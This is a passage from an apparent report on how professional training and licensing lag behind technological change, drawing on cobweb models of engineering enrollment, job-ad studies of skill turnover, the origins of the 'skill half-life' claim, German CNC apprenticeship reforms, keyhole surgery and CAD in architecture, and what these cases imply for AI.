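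The National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018) illustrates the cycle of shortage and glut with the creation of NASA in 1958, which raised demand for engineers. New engineers take about four years to train, so at first salaries jumped and employers complained of a shortage. High salaries attract more students, and when they graduate, salaries drop and people talk of a glut. Enrollment then falls, which leads to the next shortage.

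The same thing happens in reverse when demand falls, as it might if AI took over part of an occupation's work. Let q be the number of new graduates in each training period, in thousands, and let the wage be their starting salary in thousands of dollars. Suppose that

*wage = 80 − q*

*q = 0.8 × the wage one training period earlier*

In the first equation, employers pay less when there are more graduates to choose from. In the second, more students enter when pay is high. Before demand falls, the first equation is wage = 100 − q, and the market is steady with 44.4 thousand graduates earning $55,600. When demand falls, 44.4 thousand students are already in training.

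| Training periods since demand fell | Graduates (thousands) | Starting salary ($ thousands) | Years passed if training takes 4 years | Years passed if training takes 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.4 | 35.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 28.4 | 51.6 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 41.2 | 38.8 | 8 | 16 |
| 3 | 31.0 | 49.0 | 12 | 24 |

Salaries eventually settle near $44,400. With each training period, the gap between the actual and the settled salary shrinks to 80 percent of its previous size and reverses direction, so about half of the initial gap remains after three periods. That takes 12 years with four-year training and 24 years with eight-year training. With the longer training, demand may well change again before the market has recovered from the first shock.

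The swings shrink here only because students respond moderately. If the 0.8 were 1, the swings would continue at the same size forever, and if it were 1.2, each swing would be larger than the last.

Syverson (1988) explains in *Engineering Undergraduate Enrollment and the Engineering Labor Market* that Freeman's full model is less mechanical. Enrollment also depends on salaries in other professions and on the previous year's enrollment, so students adjust only gradually. Salaries depend on research spending and industrial output as well as on the number of graduates. If demand keeps growing, it can absorb the additional graduates. Syverson warns that the equations would have to be re-estimated if a technological breakthrough changed how many engineers a given amount of work required. AI could be such a breakthrough, which would make forecasts based on past enrollment less reliable at the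 time students most needed them.

Economists who assume rational expectations think students predict future salaries using all the information available to them, rather than just looking at today's salaries, and don't keep making the same kind of mistake. Students in the example would realize that $35,600 was a temporary low and that salaries were heading for $44,400. The right number would enroll, and salaries would settle after one training period.

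Even some foresight helps a great deal. If half the students forecast correctly, allowing for the other half's mistakes, salaries would run 35.6, 47.0 and 43.7. Syverson reports that an economist who applied rational expectations to the market for lawyers concluded that cobweb swings did not describe it. But foresight can't help students who are already in training when an unexpected change arrives, and longer training puts more students in that position.

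Schools can make a related mistake even if students forecast well. *Training for Obsolescence* (Peterson, 2025) models a school that shifts teaching time toward skills that AI makes easier to teach, without considering that AI may also lower the pay for those skills. Peterson's example is programming, where AI tutors help students learn to code while AI assistants take over routine coding. In the model, the mismatch grows as AI becomes more widespread.

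Peterson's evidence that the skills AI can help teach are also the ones it can replace at work is preliminary. Twenty educators rated how much AI would help in teaching various skills, and he compared their ratings with an index, built with a language model, of how easily AI could replace those skills at work. The correlation across 90 skills was moderate (0.38 on a scale from −1 to 1). Both measures are predictions, not records of what happened in classrooms or workplaces.

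The delay is longer still for experienced staff. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) assumes that people learn to judge work by first doing it themselves, so in its model the supply of senior evaluators depends on how many beginners employers hired years earlier. If AI leads employers to hire fewer beginners, the number of seniors does not start to fall until the missing beginners would have become senior, and half of the eventual decline takes about two decades more. Employers could cut entry-level jobs for years before noticing a shortage of people able to check the AI's work.

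### When it pays to wait

When nobody knows which skills will last, postponing the choice of what to specialize in can be worthwhile. Economists call the benefit of being able to decide later option value. *The Three Axes of Success* (2026), a framework for career decisions, recommends building portable skills early in a career if the benefit of being able to switch more easily later outweighs the immediate gain from specializing.

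Suppose field A will pay $100,000 a year if people keep doing its main tasks and $50,000 if AI takes them over, and the two outcomes are equally likely. Field B pays $70,000 either way. A student who commits to A now can expect an average of $75,000 a year, or $3 million over 40 years. If she instead spends two years on general study and by then knows what will happen to A, she can choose A if it will pay $100,000 and B if it won't. Her expected pay rises to $85,000 a year, or $3.23 million over the remaining 38 years.

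She gives up earnings now for higher earnings later, so with interest at 3 percent a year, the $230,000 gain is worth only about $70,000 today. Two more years of tuition could use that up.

Waiting also has to produce information that could change her choice. If she knows no more about A after two years than before, she has lost two years of pay. If field B paid only $40,000, she would choose A whatever happened, so she would gain nothing by finding out. With AI, new uncertainties may also appear as fast as old ones are resolved, in which case someone who always waits for more certainty will never specialize.

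A student who is unsure which occupation to train for often loses less by starting with courses that count toward several than by waiting. A first year of biology and chemistry, for example, can count toward nursing, pharmacy or laboratory work, so she can put off choosing among them without delaying graduation. But this leaves her less time to learn the specific skills that raise starting pay. Licensing also makes it harder to switch after she has chosen, because a nurse who wants to become a pharmacist needs another degree and another exam.

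Schools can postpone decisions in the same way. In the mixed curriculum above, suppose the school fixes the durable 70 percent seven years before graduation but chooses the tools only one year before. About 76 percent of the tool content is then still relevant at graduation instead of 14 percent, which raises the share for the whole curriculum from 64 to 82 percent. The degree stays the same length, but teachers have less time to learn the tools before they teach them. Choosing tools this late is also hard to combine with a licensing exam that tests specific tools, because of notice rules such as NCBE's one-year minimum.

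## Job advertisements and syllabi as measures of how fast skills change

To estimate how quickly professional training becomes outdated, researchers need records of what jobs required at different dates. Job advertisements are the largest such record, and course syllabi show what colleges were teaching at the same time. Both are indirect measures, since employers leave some requirements out of ads and teachers don't always follow their syllabi.

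### What employers asked for in 2007 and 2019

Deming and Noray compared US job ads from 2007 and 2019 using data from Burning Glass Technologies. The company gathered ads from more than 40,000 job boards and company websites, removed duplicates and turned the wording of each ad into a list of skills. The sample had about 22.7 million ads, roughly 80 percent from 2019, and each ad listed nine skills on average. The skills ranged from vague ones, such as "detail-oriented", to concrete ones, such as drawing blood.

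Deming and Noray counted a skill as new if it appeared at least 1,000 times in 2019 and either did not exist in 2007 or had become 20 times more frequent since then. They counted a skill as old if it appeared at least 1,000 times in 2007 and by 2019 had either vanished or become one fifth as frequent. These thresholds are arbitrary, but other choices gave similar results.

Many more employers advertised online in 2019, so a raw comparison would have mixed changes in jobs with changes in who was hiring. Deming and Noray therefore compared ads that the same employer placed for the same occupation in the same metropolitan area. They also adjusted for the number of skills listed and the education and experience required.

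In 2019, about 29 percent of these comparable ads listed at least one new skill. The share was 47 percent for computer and mathematical jobs and under 20 percent in education, law, and community and social services. Skills also disappeared fastest in computing, where about 16 percent of the 2007 ads listed a skill that was obsolete by 2019. An ad counts as changed even if only one of its nine skills is new, so the 47 percent figure does not measure how much of a programmer's work was new.

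Particular software products accounted for about a third of the overall change. Demand grew for the programming languages Python and R and fell for the page-layout program QuarkXPress. In healthcare, the new requirements included electronic medical records and a set of billing codes that changed in 2015. The share of science and technology ads that listed machine learning or AI rose from 3.9 percent in 2007 to 20.4 percent in 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released.

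About 41 percent of ads for computing, engineering and architecture jobs asked for a new skill, both at entry level and for people with 12 or more years of experience. In other occupations, the share was 29 percent at entry level and 24 percent for jobs requiring at least four years of experience. A shorter lead time would help new graduates in technical fields, but not people who had already graduated.

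### Slow change in licensed fields

Deming and Noray also gave each occupation a score for overall skill change. They added up how much each skill's share of ads changed between 2007 and 2019, counting increases and decreases alike. A skill that went from 10 to 30 percent of ads would add 0.2 to the score, before an adjustment for growth in the number and length of ads.

Computing and engineering were among the fastest-changing occupations. The slowest-changing professional occupations were almost all in education and healthcare, where many jobs require a license or certification. If the skills required in those fields really did change slowly before generative AI, long lead times did limited harm there.

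However, Deming and Noray warn that ads may understate change in jobs with formal barriers to entry. If medical schools start teaching a new technique, hospitals may not need to mention it, because they know recent graduates have learned it. A hospital advertising for a registered nurse can likewise rely on the license to cover hundreds of skills the ad doesn't list. Ads are therefore least informative about professions with the most steps between a new skill and a licensed graduate.

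Practice analyses avoid this problem, but the nursing exam blueprints based on them are too broad to confirm that the work changed slowly. Ads from 2019 cannot show whether change has sped up since.

### Earnings by college major

Deming and Noray gave each college major the average skill-change score of the jobs its graduates held at ages 23 to 26. Computer science and engineering had the highest scores. Education had the lowest, because nearly two-thirds of education majors become teachers. Biology was near the middle because few biology graduates become biologists.

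They then compared these scores with earnings in US Census Bureau surveys from 2009 to 2017. A major whose score was one standard deviation higher, roughly the gap between engineering and history, was associated with 30 percent higher earnings at age 24 but only 20 percent higher at age 50. Without education majors, the advantage shrank from 52 to 16 percent between those ages. Public school teachers affect the result because fixed salary scales determine their raises, whatever happens to the value of their skills.

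The premium for business majors fell from about 38 percent early in their careers to 20 percent by age 50, a steeper drop than in computer science and engineering. The premium for natural and social science majors grew with age, although in the natural sciences this was partly because so many went to graduate school.

These surveys did not follow the same people over time. The 50-year-olds had attended college decades before the 24-year-olds, so changes in the degrees or in who chose them could explain some of the difference. A separate survey of college graduates from 1993 to 2017 showed a similar pattern, so the result is less likely to be peculiar to one group. The fast-changing majors still paid more at 50, so the decline supports updating specific training rather than abandoning it.

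### Advertisements since 2021

Burning Glass is now part of Lightcast, a company that sells labor-market data to employers, colleges and governments. *The Speed of Skill Change* (Lightcast, 2025) compares US job ads from 2021 and 2024 and scores every occupation from 0 to 100 on how much its skills changed. Over those three years, 32 percent of the required skills changed in the average occupation, and 75 percent changed in the most changed quarter of occupations (Lightcast, 2025). *The UK Skills Revolution* (Lightcast, 2025) gives a similar average for Britain, where the top 20 skills for a typical job changed by 33 percent.

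The American average hides how uneven the change was. It weights all occupations equally, so if the most changed quarter averaged 75 percent, the other three quarters must have averaged about 18 percent:

*(32 − 0.25 × 75) / 0.75 ≈ 18*

A college that assumed a third of the skills in every occupation had changed would overestimate the need for new content in most of its programs and badly underestimate it in a few.

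Lightcast also reports almost as much change in the latest three years as in the previous five, which would make the yearly rate up to two-thirds higher. Lightcast ranks AI as the biggest cause, ahead of sustainability and cybersecurity. But the pandemic made 2021 an unusual year for hiring, and employers may add "AI" to an ad to look modern before the job itself has changed.

Lightcast has a commercial interest in these findings, since customers have more reason to buy frequent data if skills change quickly. Its British report calls for a "genuinely data-driven skills system", which would use the kind of data Lightcast sells. The numbers may still be right, but this interest is a reason to look for independent work that uses published definitions, such as Deming and Noray's.

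Lightcast's data also provide evidence of stability. Lightcast analyzed more than 75 million job ads on behalf of America Succeeds, a nonprofit that promotes "durable skills" such as communication and leadership. *New Research with America Succeeds Tracks The Growing Demand for Durable Skills* (2025) reports that employers asked for at least one of these skills in 76 percent of the ads. Employers can easily ask for communication skills and never check for them, so this figure is weak evidence of how much the skills count in hiring. It is still consistent with the 32 percent, because employers can keep asking for communication while they replace one software product with another.

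Workers themselves report less change. In a survey of 1,500 US workers by TalentLMS, which sells training software, 47 percent said that some of their job skills had become outdated in the past five years, according to Security Management's *Today's Workplace Changes Outpace Current Skill-Building Strategies, Report Finds*. Respondents needed only one outdated skill to answer yes.

### The origin of the two-and-a-half-year half-life

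In July 2026, *AI-accelerated End-to-End Framework for Rapid Professional Upskilling* gave technical skills a half-life of two and a half years. Its only source for the figure was *Skills aren’t soft or hard*, a 2020 article in the magazine Chief Talent Officer by Matthew Daniel, who works on workplace learning. The article gives a half-life of five years for skills in general and two and a half for technical ones. It introduces these figures with "Research suggests" but doesn't identify the research.

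The number traces back to Daniel, though writers often credit it to IBM. *Skills Transformation For The 2021 Workplace*, a post by Malik on IBM's website at the end of 2020, used Daniel's sentence almost word for word. A 2019 IBM report by LaPrade, Mertens and colleagues, *The enterprise guide to closing the skills gap*, had given only the five-year figure, adding that the half-life was "even shorter" for technical skills. Its only source for this was *Skill, re-skill and re-skill again* (2017), a World Economic Forum article by Stephane Kasriel, who ran the freelancing platform Upwork at the time. Kasriel wrote that *if* a skill's half-life is about five years, people should reassess their skills every two or three years. He gave no source for the five-year assumption, which IBM presented as an estimate.

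The two-and-a-half-year figure is much older than any of these. In the mid-1990s, Smerdon wrote in the article *Lifelong Learning for Engineers* that a decade earlier "a group of experts" had estimated the half-life of engineers' technical skills at 7.5 years for mechanical engineers, 5 for electrical engineers and 2.5 for software engineers. Smerdon did not name the experts or describe any measurement. Daniel's article sorts skills into perishable, semi-durable and durable with cut-offs at 2.5 and 7.5 years, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that his numbers come from the same estimate.

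If so, a guess about software engineers in the 1980s is now cited as a fact about all technical skills in the 2020s. The guess predates the web, and nobody in this chain of citations reports having checked it.

The idea of a half-life for professional knowledge goes back further. In the early 1960s, *Time* reported "one estimate" that half of what new engineering graduates knew would be obsolete in about ten years, by 1973. Zelikoff's 1969 study of engineering course names offered actual measurements. In *Letters to the Editor* (1969), one reader welcomed the attempt to quantify the problem but disputed Zelikoff's conclusion that engineers' interest in management degrees was a sign that they felt obsolete. The reader thought it more likely that they wanted promotions, which most engineering firms gave only to managers.

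Daniel has since rejected the statistic he helped spread. In 2024 he wrote for ERE that the half-life framework had not been updated in 50 years, and that it encouraged companies to replace serious training with short videos. He considers the number "garbage", according to RedThread Research's summary of a podcast interview with him, *Debunking the Proposed Half-Life of a Skill*. Daniel worked for Guild, which arranges education programs for employers, so he had a commercial interest in this position too, but his criticism of the evidence is correct.

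### Why turnover in advertisements is not a half-life

A half-life calculated from job ads is not a reliable replacement for the old guess. If 32 percent of skills change in three years, the constant-decay formula gives a half-life of about 5.4 years. The same formula gives about 48 years for computing, where Deming and Noray found that 16 percent of ads listed a skill that became obsolete over 12 years. Computing skills would then last about nine times as long as those of the average occupation, which makes no sense because computing is one of the fastest-changing fields.

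The calculations give different results because each uses a different quantity as if it were the share of taught content that had lost its use. Lightcast measures how far the mix of requested skills has shifted, which includes additions. If an employer lists ten skills for a job and later adds five more, a third of the new list is new, but everything a graduate learned for the old list is still useful. Deming and Noray's 16 percent is the share of ads with at least one obsolete skill, and employers may still request most of the other skills in those ads.

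Skills can also disappear from ads while remaining necessary. Employers stop asking for email because they assume everyone can use it. They may also switch from "teamwork" to "collaboration", which is why Deming and Noray grouped similar phrases before analyzing some of their data. A skill may also stay in ads for years after the work has changed because managers reuse old text.

To measure a real half-life, researchers would need a fixed list of what a program taught in a particular year, and they would have to check repeatedly whether its graduates still used each item at work. They would need several checks spread over many years, because two could not show that the content lost relevance at a constant rate.

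### Employers' forecasts

Forecasts of skill change are weaker evidence than job ads because they record expectations. The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025) surveys employers about the skills they think workers will need by 2030. From their answers, it forecasts that 39 percent of core skills will change or become outdated by then. This figure often appears beside the half-life claim as if both were measurements.

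In his 2017 article, Kasriel wrote that 35 percent of the skills workers need would change by 2020. The two forecasts are close, although one came before generative AI and the other after it. Skills may change at about that rate in any period, or people asked about the future may tend to say that around a third of it will be different. Comparing an old forecast with what the same employers later required would help show which explanation is right.

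Such surveys are still useful for learning what employers plan to do, since a company that expects to need different skills may pay for training. But a licensing board that rewrote its exam to match the survey results would test candidates on work they might never be asked to do.

### How close courses are to current research

Syllabi provide evidence of how up to date teaching is. Biasi and Ma (2025), in *Frontier Knowledge in College and Student Success*, collected about 2.2 million syllabi. Most came from 767 American four-year institutions and dated from 1998 to 2018. Another 469,100 came from seven public universities in Texas and covered about half of all courses there up to 2022.

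Biasi and Ma compared each syllabus with some 20 million articles from leading academic journals. They counted how often each document used terms from a dictionary of academic knowledge, giving distinctive terms more weight than basic ones that appear everywhere. A syllabus's score is its average similarity to recent articles divided by its average similarity to older ones, so averages of 0.06 and 0.05 would give a score of 1.2. The cutoff between recent and older articles depends on the field, because some fields change faster than others.

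A 2020 computer science course that taught Julia, a programming language from 2009, would score higher than one that taught the much older Visual Basic. Biasi and Ma checked the measure and found that graduate courses scored highest and introductory courses lowest, and that syllabi with newer reading lists scored higher.

Courses differed widely in how recent their content was. Moving from a course at the 25th percentile to one at the 75th was equivalent to replacing about 79 percent of the syllabus's content with newer knowledge. At least 21 percent of the variation was between courses that different instructors taught at the same school, while differences between institutions, fields and course levels explained much less. Two students at one university can therefore get very different exposure to recent work, which a national average of how outdated college teaching is would not show.

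But a course's coverage of recent research doesn't show how well it matches new job requirements. A pharmacology course could score well for covering recent work on cell receptors and still omit the prescribing software that every local hospital uses. A course on taking a patient's history could score poorly even though it teaches what a new nurse needs. The data also end too early to show how teachers responded to ChatGPT.

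### What newer content did for students in Texas

Students who take up-to-date courses may already be more ambitious, so comparing their later success with that of other students would not show the courses' effect. Biasi and Ma avoided this problem by using the fact that students in Texas can see a course's previous syllabus when they register, but not the new one. Among students who chose a course after seeing similar old syllabi, some happened to get a substantial update and others did not.

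Biasi and Ma linked the syllabi to the students' transcripts, degrees and later earnings. The table shows the estimated effects of raising the average score of a student's courses by one standard deviation.

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Chance of graduating | +4% |
| Chance of staying in the same major | +3% |
| Chance of going on to graduate study | +11% |
| Earnings 1 to 3 years after graduation | +3% |
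| Earnings 4 to 6 years after graduation | +7% |

The educational gains were largest for students of average ability and for those who had transferred from two-year colleges. Biasi and Ma think that newer material motivated students who could master it but were at some risk of dropping out. Students from poorer families gained most in graduate school attendance, while those from richer families gained most in pay. Updating a course may help poorer students get further in education without closing the later pay gap between them and richer students.

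The design deals well with students' choices, but it is harder to separate the effect of the content from that of the teacher, because a teacher who revises a syllabus may also prepare better classes. The earnings effect grew, which suggests that recent content did not lose its value within a few years of graduation, although some of the gain came from the additional education.

Course content usually changed little from year to year, then moved sharply toward recent research when a new instructor took over. Instructors with more publications, citations and grants taught more recent material, especially in graduate courses and when their own research matched the subject. A university can therefore update a course by assigning it to someone else, which takes a term or two instead of the years it takes to revise an accreditation standard.

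In a licensed profession, a teacher who is an active researcher would still have to cover the required competencies and prepare students for the existing exam, and may know little about how hospitals or law firms have changed. A teacher who still sees patients or clients might be the best person to keep a course on practical skills current, but this cannot be tested with data on publications and grants.

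## Studies of past technology shifts in trained occupations

People who qualify just before the training for their occupation changes may spend decades competing with colleagues who learned the new skills. In 1987, Germany made computer-controlled machining compulsory in an apprenticeship, and its employment records show what happened to workers who had qualified under the old rules.

### The German machining reform

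Machining metal operators make precision parts such as cogs and screws. Until the mid-1980s they used separate manual machines for drilling, turning and milling, and each apprentice specialized in one of them. Computer numerical control (CNC) combined these processes in a single machine that follows a program. Operators then had to write and debug programs, and even a slight mistake could damage the machine.

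The new curriculum required at least eight weeks of CNC programming and 26 weeks on non-manual machines. Apprentices had to make a part on a CNC machine in their final exam, and the apprenticeship grew from three years to three and a half. Firms had a grace period, and only 45 percent of the apprentices who started in 1987 followed the new curriculum. Two years later, 95 percent did. The higher standard temporarily reduced the number of training places because many small firms lacked instructors or spare machines and stopped training.

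Janssen and Mohrenweiser (2018), in *The Shelf Life of Incumbent Workers during Accelerating Technological Change*, followed 9,075 operators who graduated between 1984 and 1989, before CNC training was compulsory. The first graduates of the new curriculum entered the labor market in 1991, and the records run to 2010.

The comparison group was 10,846 metal mechanics, who assemble parts and don't use CNC machines. They had trained in the same firms as the operators, graduated in the same years, belonged to the same union and gone through the same recessions. If, for example, both groups earned 100 before 1991, and operators later earned 110 and mechanics 113, the estimated loss would be 3, because without the newcomers the operators would presumably have kept pace with the mechanics. That assumption is reasonable because the two groups' earnings were almost identical before 1991.

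### What the older graduates lost

After 1991 the operators' daily wages fell about 3 percent behind, and the gap remained in 2010. Operators who graduated in 1984 lost about 5 percent and those who graduated in 1989 lost about 2 percent, probably because some of the later graduates had already learned CNC from their employers. Discounted at 5 percent a year, the total loss was about 70 percent of one year's earnings. American workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs lost far more, between 171 and 250 percent of a year's earnings.

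Few of the operators became unemployed for long. Their chance of being out of work at some point in a year rose by up to two percentage points, then soon returned to normal. But they became about 10 points less likely to stay in the occupation they had trained for. Even among those who remained with their original firm, the drop was 7 points. Most of the operators stayed in metalworking, while some moved to low-paid service jobs.

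The operators also missed promotions. A German worker who wants to become a foreman usually needs a further certificate as a master craftsman or technician. Only about 16 percent of the operators got one, and the newcomers' arrival lowered their chances by about 5 percentage points. Most of the operators were still in their twenties in 1991, so they had plenty of time to benefit from retraining. Janssen and Mohrenweiser suggest that the operators lacked the time to retrain or couldn't get access to the expensive machines, and that employers found it cheaper to hire new graduates. This is plausible, but employment records can't confirm it.

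CNC machines might have lowered the value of manual skills no matter who ran them, but two findings suggest that the newcomers also mattered. The gap opened when the newcomers arrived, years after CNC had begun to spread, and operators who trained under the new curriculum did not fall behind the mechanics. The two causes are hard to separate fully because firms may have bought more CNC machines once they could hire people to run them.

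By the early 2000s, better software had made CNC programming much simpler, so the difficult version of the skill was valuable for only about ten years after the first graduates brought it to work. Yet the older operators were still earning less in 2010. By then many had changed occupation or missed a promotion, which simpler programming could not reverse.

### Other German apprenticeships

Salomons, vom Baur and Zierahn-Weilage (2025), in *Expertise at Work*, studied 365 curriculum updates across German apprenticeships to find out whether such losses are common. They compared full-time workers who had been in the same occupation for at least five years when its curriculum changed with similar workers in occupations without a change.

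| Age when the curriculum changed | Change in daily wages after five years |
|---|---|
| 24–34 | No significant change |
| 35–44 | −2.2% |
| 45–54 | −3.3% |
| 55–65 | −9.7% |

Adjusting for each occupation's exposure to new technology reduced the oldest group's estimated loss to 7.5 percent. Some of the harm therefore probably came from the technology rather than from competition with newly trained colleagues.

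The youngest group's result seems to contradict the machining study, in which young workers were worse off for two decades. The size of the change may explain the difference, since CNC replaced the occupation's main machine and most updates are less drastic. Five years may also be too short for missed promotions to show up in wages. In both studies, young workers became more likely to switch occupations.

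Over their first five years at work, graduates of the updated curricula earned up to 3.3 percent more than the last graduates of the old ones, relative to occupations without an update. The gain was larger in occupations with high exposure to technology. It appeared only from the third group of apprentices onward, perhaps because firms needed time to learn to teach the new material well. If so, a lead time that ends with the first graduates is about two years too short.

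These results cover most German apprenticeships but leave out training in health, education and social services, where many of the licensed occupations are.

### Vocational and general education over a career

Vocational training helps young people find work. The OECD reports that, on average across its member countries, 83 percent of 25- to 34-year-olds with a vocational qualification have a job, compared with 73 percent of those with a general one.

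*General Education, Vocational Education, and Labor-Market Outcomes over the Life-Cycle* (Hanushek, Schwerdt and colleagues, 2015) used a mid-1990s survey of men in 11 countries with large vocational systems to estimate how long the early employment advantage of vocational education lasts. At age 16, men with a general education were 6.9 percentage points less likely to be employed than men with a vocational education. The gap closed by 2.1 points every ten years, so it disappeared after about 33 years, and from age 49 the generally educated men were more likely to have a job.

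The reversal was strongest in Denmark, Germany and Switzerland, where apprentices divide their time between school and a firm. In the United States and three other countries with little vocational schooling, there was almost no difference. The American result is weak evidence, however, because 60 percent of respondents reported schooling that fit neither the vocational nor the general category.

Men in vocational jobs might stop working earlier because the jobs are physically hard. Hanushek and colleagues tested this with German data from 2006 by leaving out occupations in which most people often stand at work. Vocationally educated men still started with an employment rate 13.6 percentage points above that of men with a general education, lost that lead at 43 and were 11.5 points behind by 65. Men with a general education overtook them in earnings much sooner, at around 30.

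Some of these men might also prefer to retire early. To rule this out, the researchers looked at 3,417 Austrian workers whose plants had closed, since workers don't choose when their plant closes. Blue-collar workers were more successful than white-collar workers at staying employed if they were under 50 when the plant closed, and less successful if they were older. The Austrian records don't include education, so the researchers used blue-collar work as a rough substitute for vocational training, although many white-collar workers had vocational training too.

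A more serious objection is that the survey, like the earnings data Deming and Noray used, compared people of different generations. If general schools used to admit only the strongest students, older men with a general education would do well whatever they had learned. When Hanushek and colleagues adjusted for literacy and numeracy scores, the age at which men with a general education began to do better rose from 49 to 54. Selection therefore explains part of the pattern, and traits the survey did not measure could explain more.

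Studies that use admission cutoffs handle this problem better. VoxEU describes one by Silliman and Virtanen (2021) of Finnish teenagers who had applied to both vocational and general schools. Applicants just above and just below a cutoff were nearly identical, so differences in their later incomes can be attributed to the type of school. Admission to the vocational track raised income, and the gain was still there in their early thirties, though the study can't show whether it lasts to age 50.

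More recent evidence also complicates the reversal. *Variation in employment inequality between workers with vocational and general education* (2026) uses more than a million yearly records of individuals in Australia, Germany, South Korea, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Late-career disadvantages appeared mainly among people with vocational qualifications above secondary level. Those with secondary vocational qualifications often did at least as well as general graduates throughout their careers. The reversal was not consistently larger in countries with more specialized training, which is evidence against outdated specific skills being the main cause.

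By contrast, Hanushek and colleagues found a slightly stronger reversal at secondary level in their German data. The two studies classify education differently, which may explain the conflict. The early advantage of vocational training is well established, but the later disadvantage seems to depend on the country, the level of education and the definitions used.

Like Krueger and Kumar, Hanushek and colleagues counted all university degrees as general education, so their results are only indirect evidence about professions such as medicine and architecture.

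### Surgeons who had to learn a new operation

In Germany, machine operators who never learned computer numerical control (CNC) mostly harmed their own careers, but when surgeons have to learn a new technique, patients bear much of the risk.

In keyhole gallbladder surgery, a surgeon works through small cuts with long instruments while watching a video screen. American surgeons began using the method in 1988, and by 1992 they were using it for about 80 percent of gallbladder removals. Patients asked for it because it caused less pain and let them go home sooner. Most of the surgeons had already finished their formal training, and many learned the operation in short courses, often over a weekend with practice on pigs.

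In keyhole gallbladder surgery, the surgeon works from a flat image on a screen and can't feel the tissue directly. The most feared mistake is cutting the main bile duct instead of the small duct that leads to the gallbladder. In 1991 the Southern Surgeons Club, a group of American surgeons, reported on 1,518 of these operations. Surgeons injured the bile duct in 0.5 percent of them, compared with a usual estimate of 0.1 to 0.2 percent for open surgery. The rate was 2.2 percent among each surgical group's first 13 patients and 0.1 percent among later patients.

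Most of the extra danger therefore came at the start, when supervision could have helped most. In 1992 New York State told hospitals to require supervised operations before surgeons did the procedure alone. A national test of keyhole skills did not appear until 2004, and the American Board of Surgery, which certifies surgeons, made it compulsory for new applicants only around 2010. Hospitals had by then been teaching the operation to trainees for well over a decade, so training lagged less than testing did. But the test requirement came about 20 years too late to protect the first patients of surgeons who had learned in weekend courses.

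### Architects and computer-aided design

Architects changed tools more gradually, moving from paper drawing to computer-aided design (CAD). Deming and Noray describe a model by MacDonald and Weisbach (2004) in which older workers' skills lose more value when technology changes faster. MacDonald and Weisbach call such workers "has-beens" and use architects, whose earnings decline with age, as their main example.

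In the model, older workers don't find it worthwhile to update their skills because they have too few working years left to recover the cost. Suppose learning CAD costs an architect $30,000 in fees and lost work, and raises her income by $3,000 a year. She would earn an extra $90,000 over 30 years but only $15,000 over five. The model fits the losses of older workers in the German updates, but it doesn't explain why machining operators in their twenties failed to catch up.

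AutoCAD, which became the standard drafting program, came out in 1982. American architecture schools design their own courses, so no single date marks when CAD entered the training. The licensing exam moved to computers in 1997, but candidates used simple drawing software made for the exam. Because the exam tested whether they could design a building rather than use a commercial program, it did not have to change with each new version of AutoCAD.

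### How far standards lagged behind adoption

| Technology | First available | In wide use | Standard changed | Years from first availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNC machining in Germany | 1970s | Around 1990 | 1987 | 8 to 17 |
| Keyhole gallbladder surgery in the US | 1988 | 1992 | Around 2010 | About 22 |
| CAD in American architecture | 1982 | 1990s | 1997, when the exam moved to computers | 15 |

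All three standards were slow when measured from the technology's first availability, but timing relative to wide use matters more for workers and patients. The German curriculum came about three years before wide use, its first graduates about one year after, and the surgical test about 18 years after.

German rule-makers seemed to act on time partly because CNC spread slowly. Their formal process is also quick. Employers, unions and a federal institute have agreed to finish an update in about a year, and it takes another six months to become law. With three years of training, the lead time could be as short as four and a half years from the official proposal.

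Salomons and colleagues found that the average curriculum lasted 15.3 years before an update. Curricula with more exposure to digital technology changed sooner. About 60 percent of them had changed after 15 years, compared with about 30 percent of the others. Even so, the effect of a major invention on curricula became clear only about 20 years after its patent.

### How far these cases apply to AI

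The 20-year delay supports the view that inventions spread through workplaces more slowly than their inventors expect. Firms have to buy equipment, reorganize the work and find people who can do it. If AI follows this pattern, schools have much more time to adapt than the pace of new model releases suggests.

But a patent often comes years before a usable product, so the figure overstates how long adoption takes once a tool works. Keyhole surgery took over in about four years because patients wanted it and hospitals could adopt it without redesigning everything else. Many AI tools run on computers that workers already have, and nearly half of the surveyed 2022 law graduates call AI an important part of their work. AI may therefore spread quickly through individual tasks such as drafting, but more slowly where a hospital or firm has to reorganize around it.

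Slow training can also slow adoption. German firms raised their investment by about 7 percent in the first year that their apprentices trained under a new curriculum, and by 13 percent in the second, according to Salomons and colleagues. A profession that delays new training because few workplaces use a technology may be helping to keep adoption low.

AI also changes more often than these technologies did. A surgeon who had done a few dozen keyhole operations could rely on that skill for years. An AI tool may change several times during one degree, so what students learn about its weaknesses could be out of date by the time they graduate. Newer versions may also be easier to use, as CNC machines became, so missing the early training would matter less.

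AI differs from these earlier technologies in that it can take over judgment, and this difference is the hardest to allow for. CNC machines did the cutting but increased the need for people who could program and solve problems. Keyhole surgery changed what surgeons saw and held, but they still decided what to cut. AI can write a CNC machine's program, and in fields such as radiology it can interpret the image.

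Salomons and colleagues point out that older workers' skills can become obsolete without any benefit to newly trained graduates, if the technology now contains the expertise that used to be scarce. A school could then update its curriculum on time and still teach a skill that employers no longer pay extra for.

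## How student numbers respond to wages and forecasts

When technology changes an occupation, schools may have to change how many people they train as well as what they teach. The number they train depends on how many students apply and how many places schools offer, and both respond with a delay. Economists have studied how students respond for longer in engineering than in any other field.

### Engineers and the cobweb

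Freeman fitted his cobweb model of shortages and gluts to the American market for engineers from 1948 to 1972. Syverson repeated the analysis for those years, extended it to 1986 and found that the model tracked engineering enrollment closely. Research spending and engineers' starting salaries relative to other graduates' earnings both mattered a good deal.

A close fit doesn't prove that students ignore the future. High salaries today may well still be high in four years, so students who plan ahead would also enroll in greater numbers when pay is good. To tell the two explanations apart, Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, tested versions of their model in which, according to a National Academies summary, students looked at future wages, past wages, both, or only current wages, the assumption that produces a cobweb. They concluded that students do look ahead, so the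 supply of engineers should swing less than Freeman's model implies. But they also found enrollment "remarkably sensitive" to career prospects.

Even students who look ahead can't anticipate every change, so the training delay still causes shortages and gluts, though smaller ones. In engineering, immigration has shortened the delay. According to a National Academies appendix on the engineering market, the number of engineers has been able to adjust within about a year since 1990, when the United States expanded temporary visas for skilled workers. Cycles are now faster, with smaller changes in pay. Licensed professions can rely less on immigration because people who trained abroad usually need a local license before they can practice.

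### Whether colleges make room

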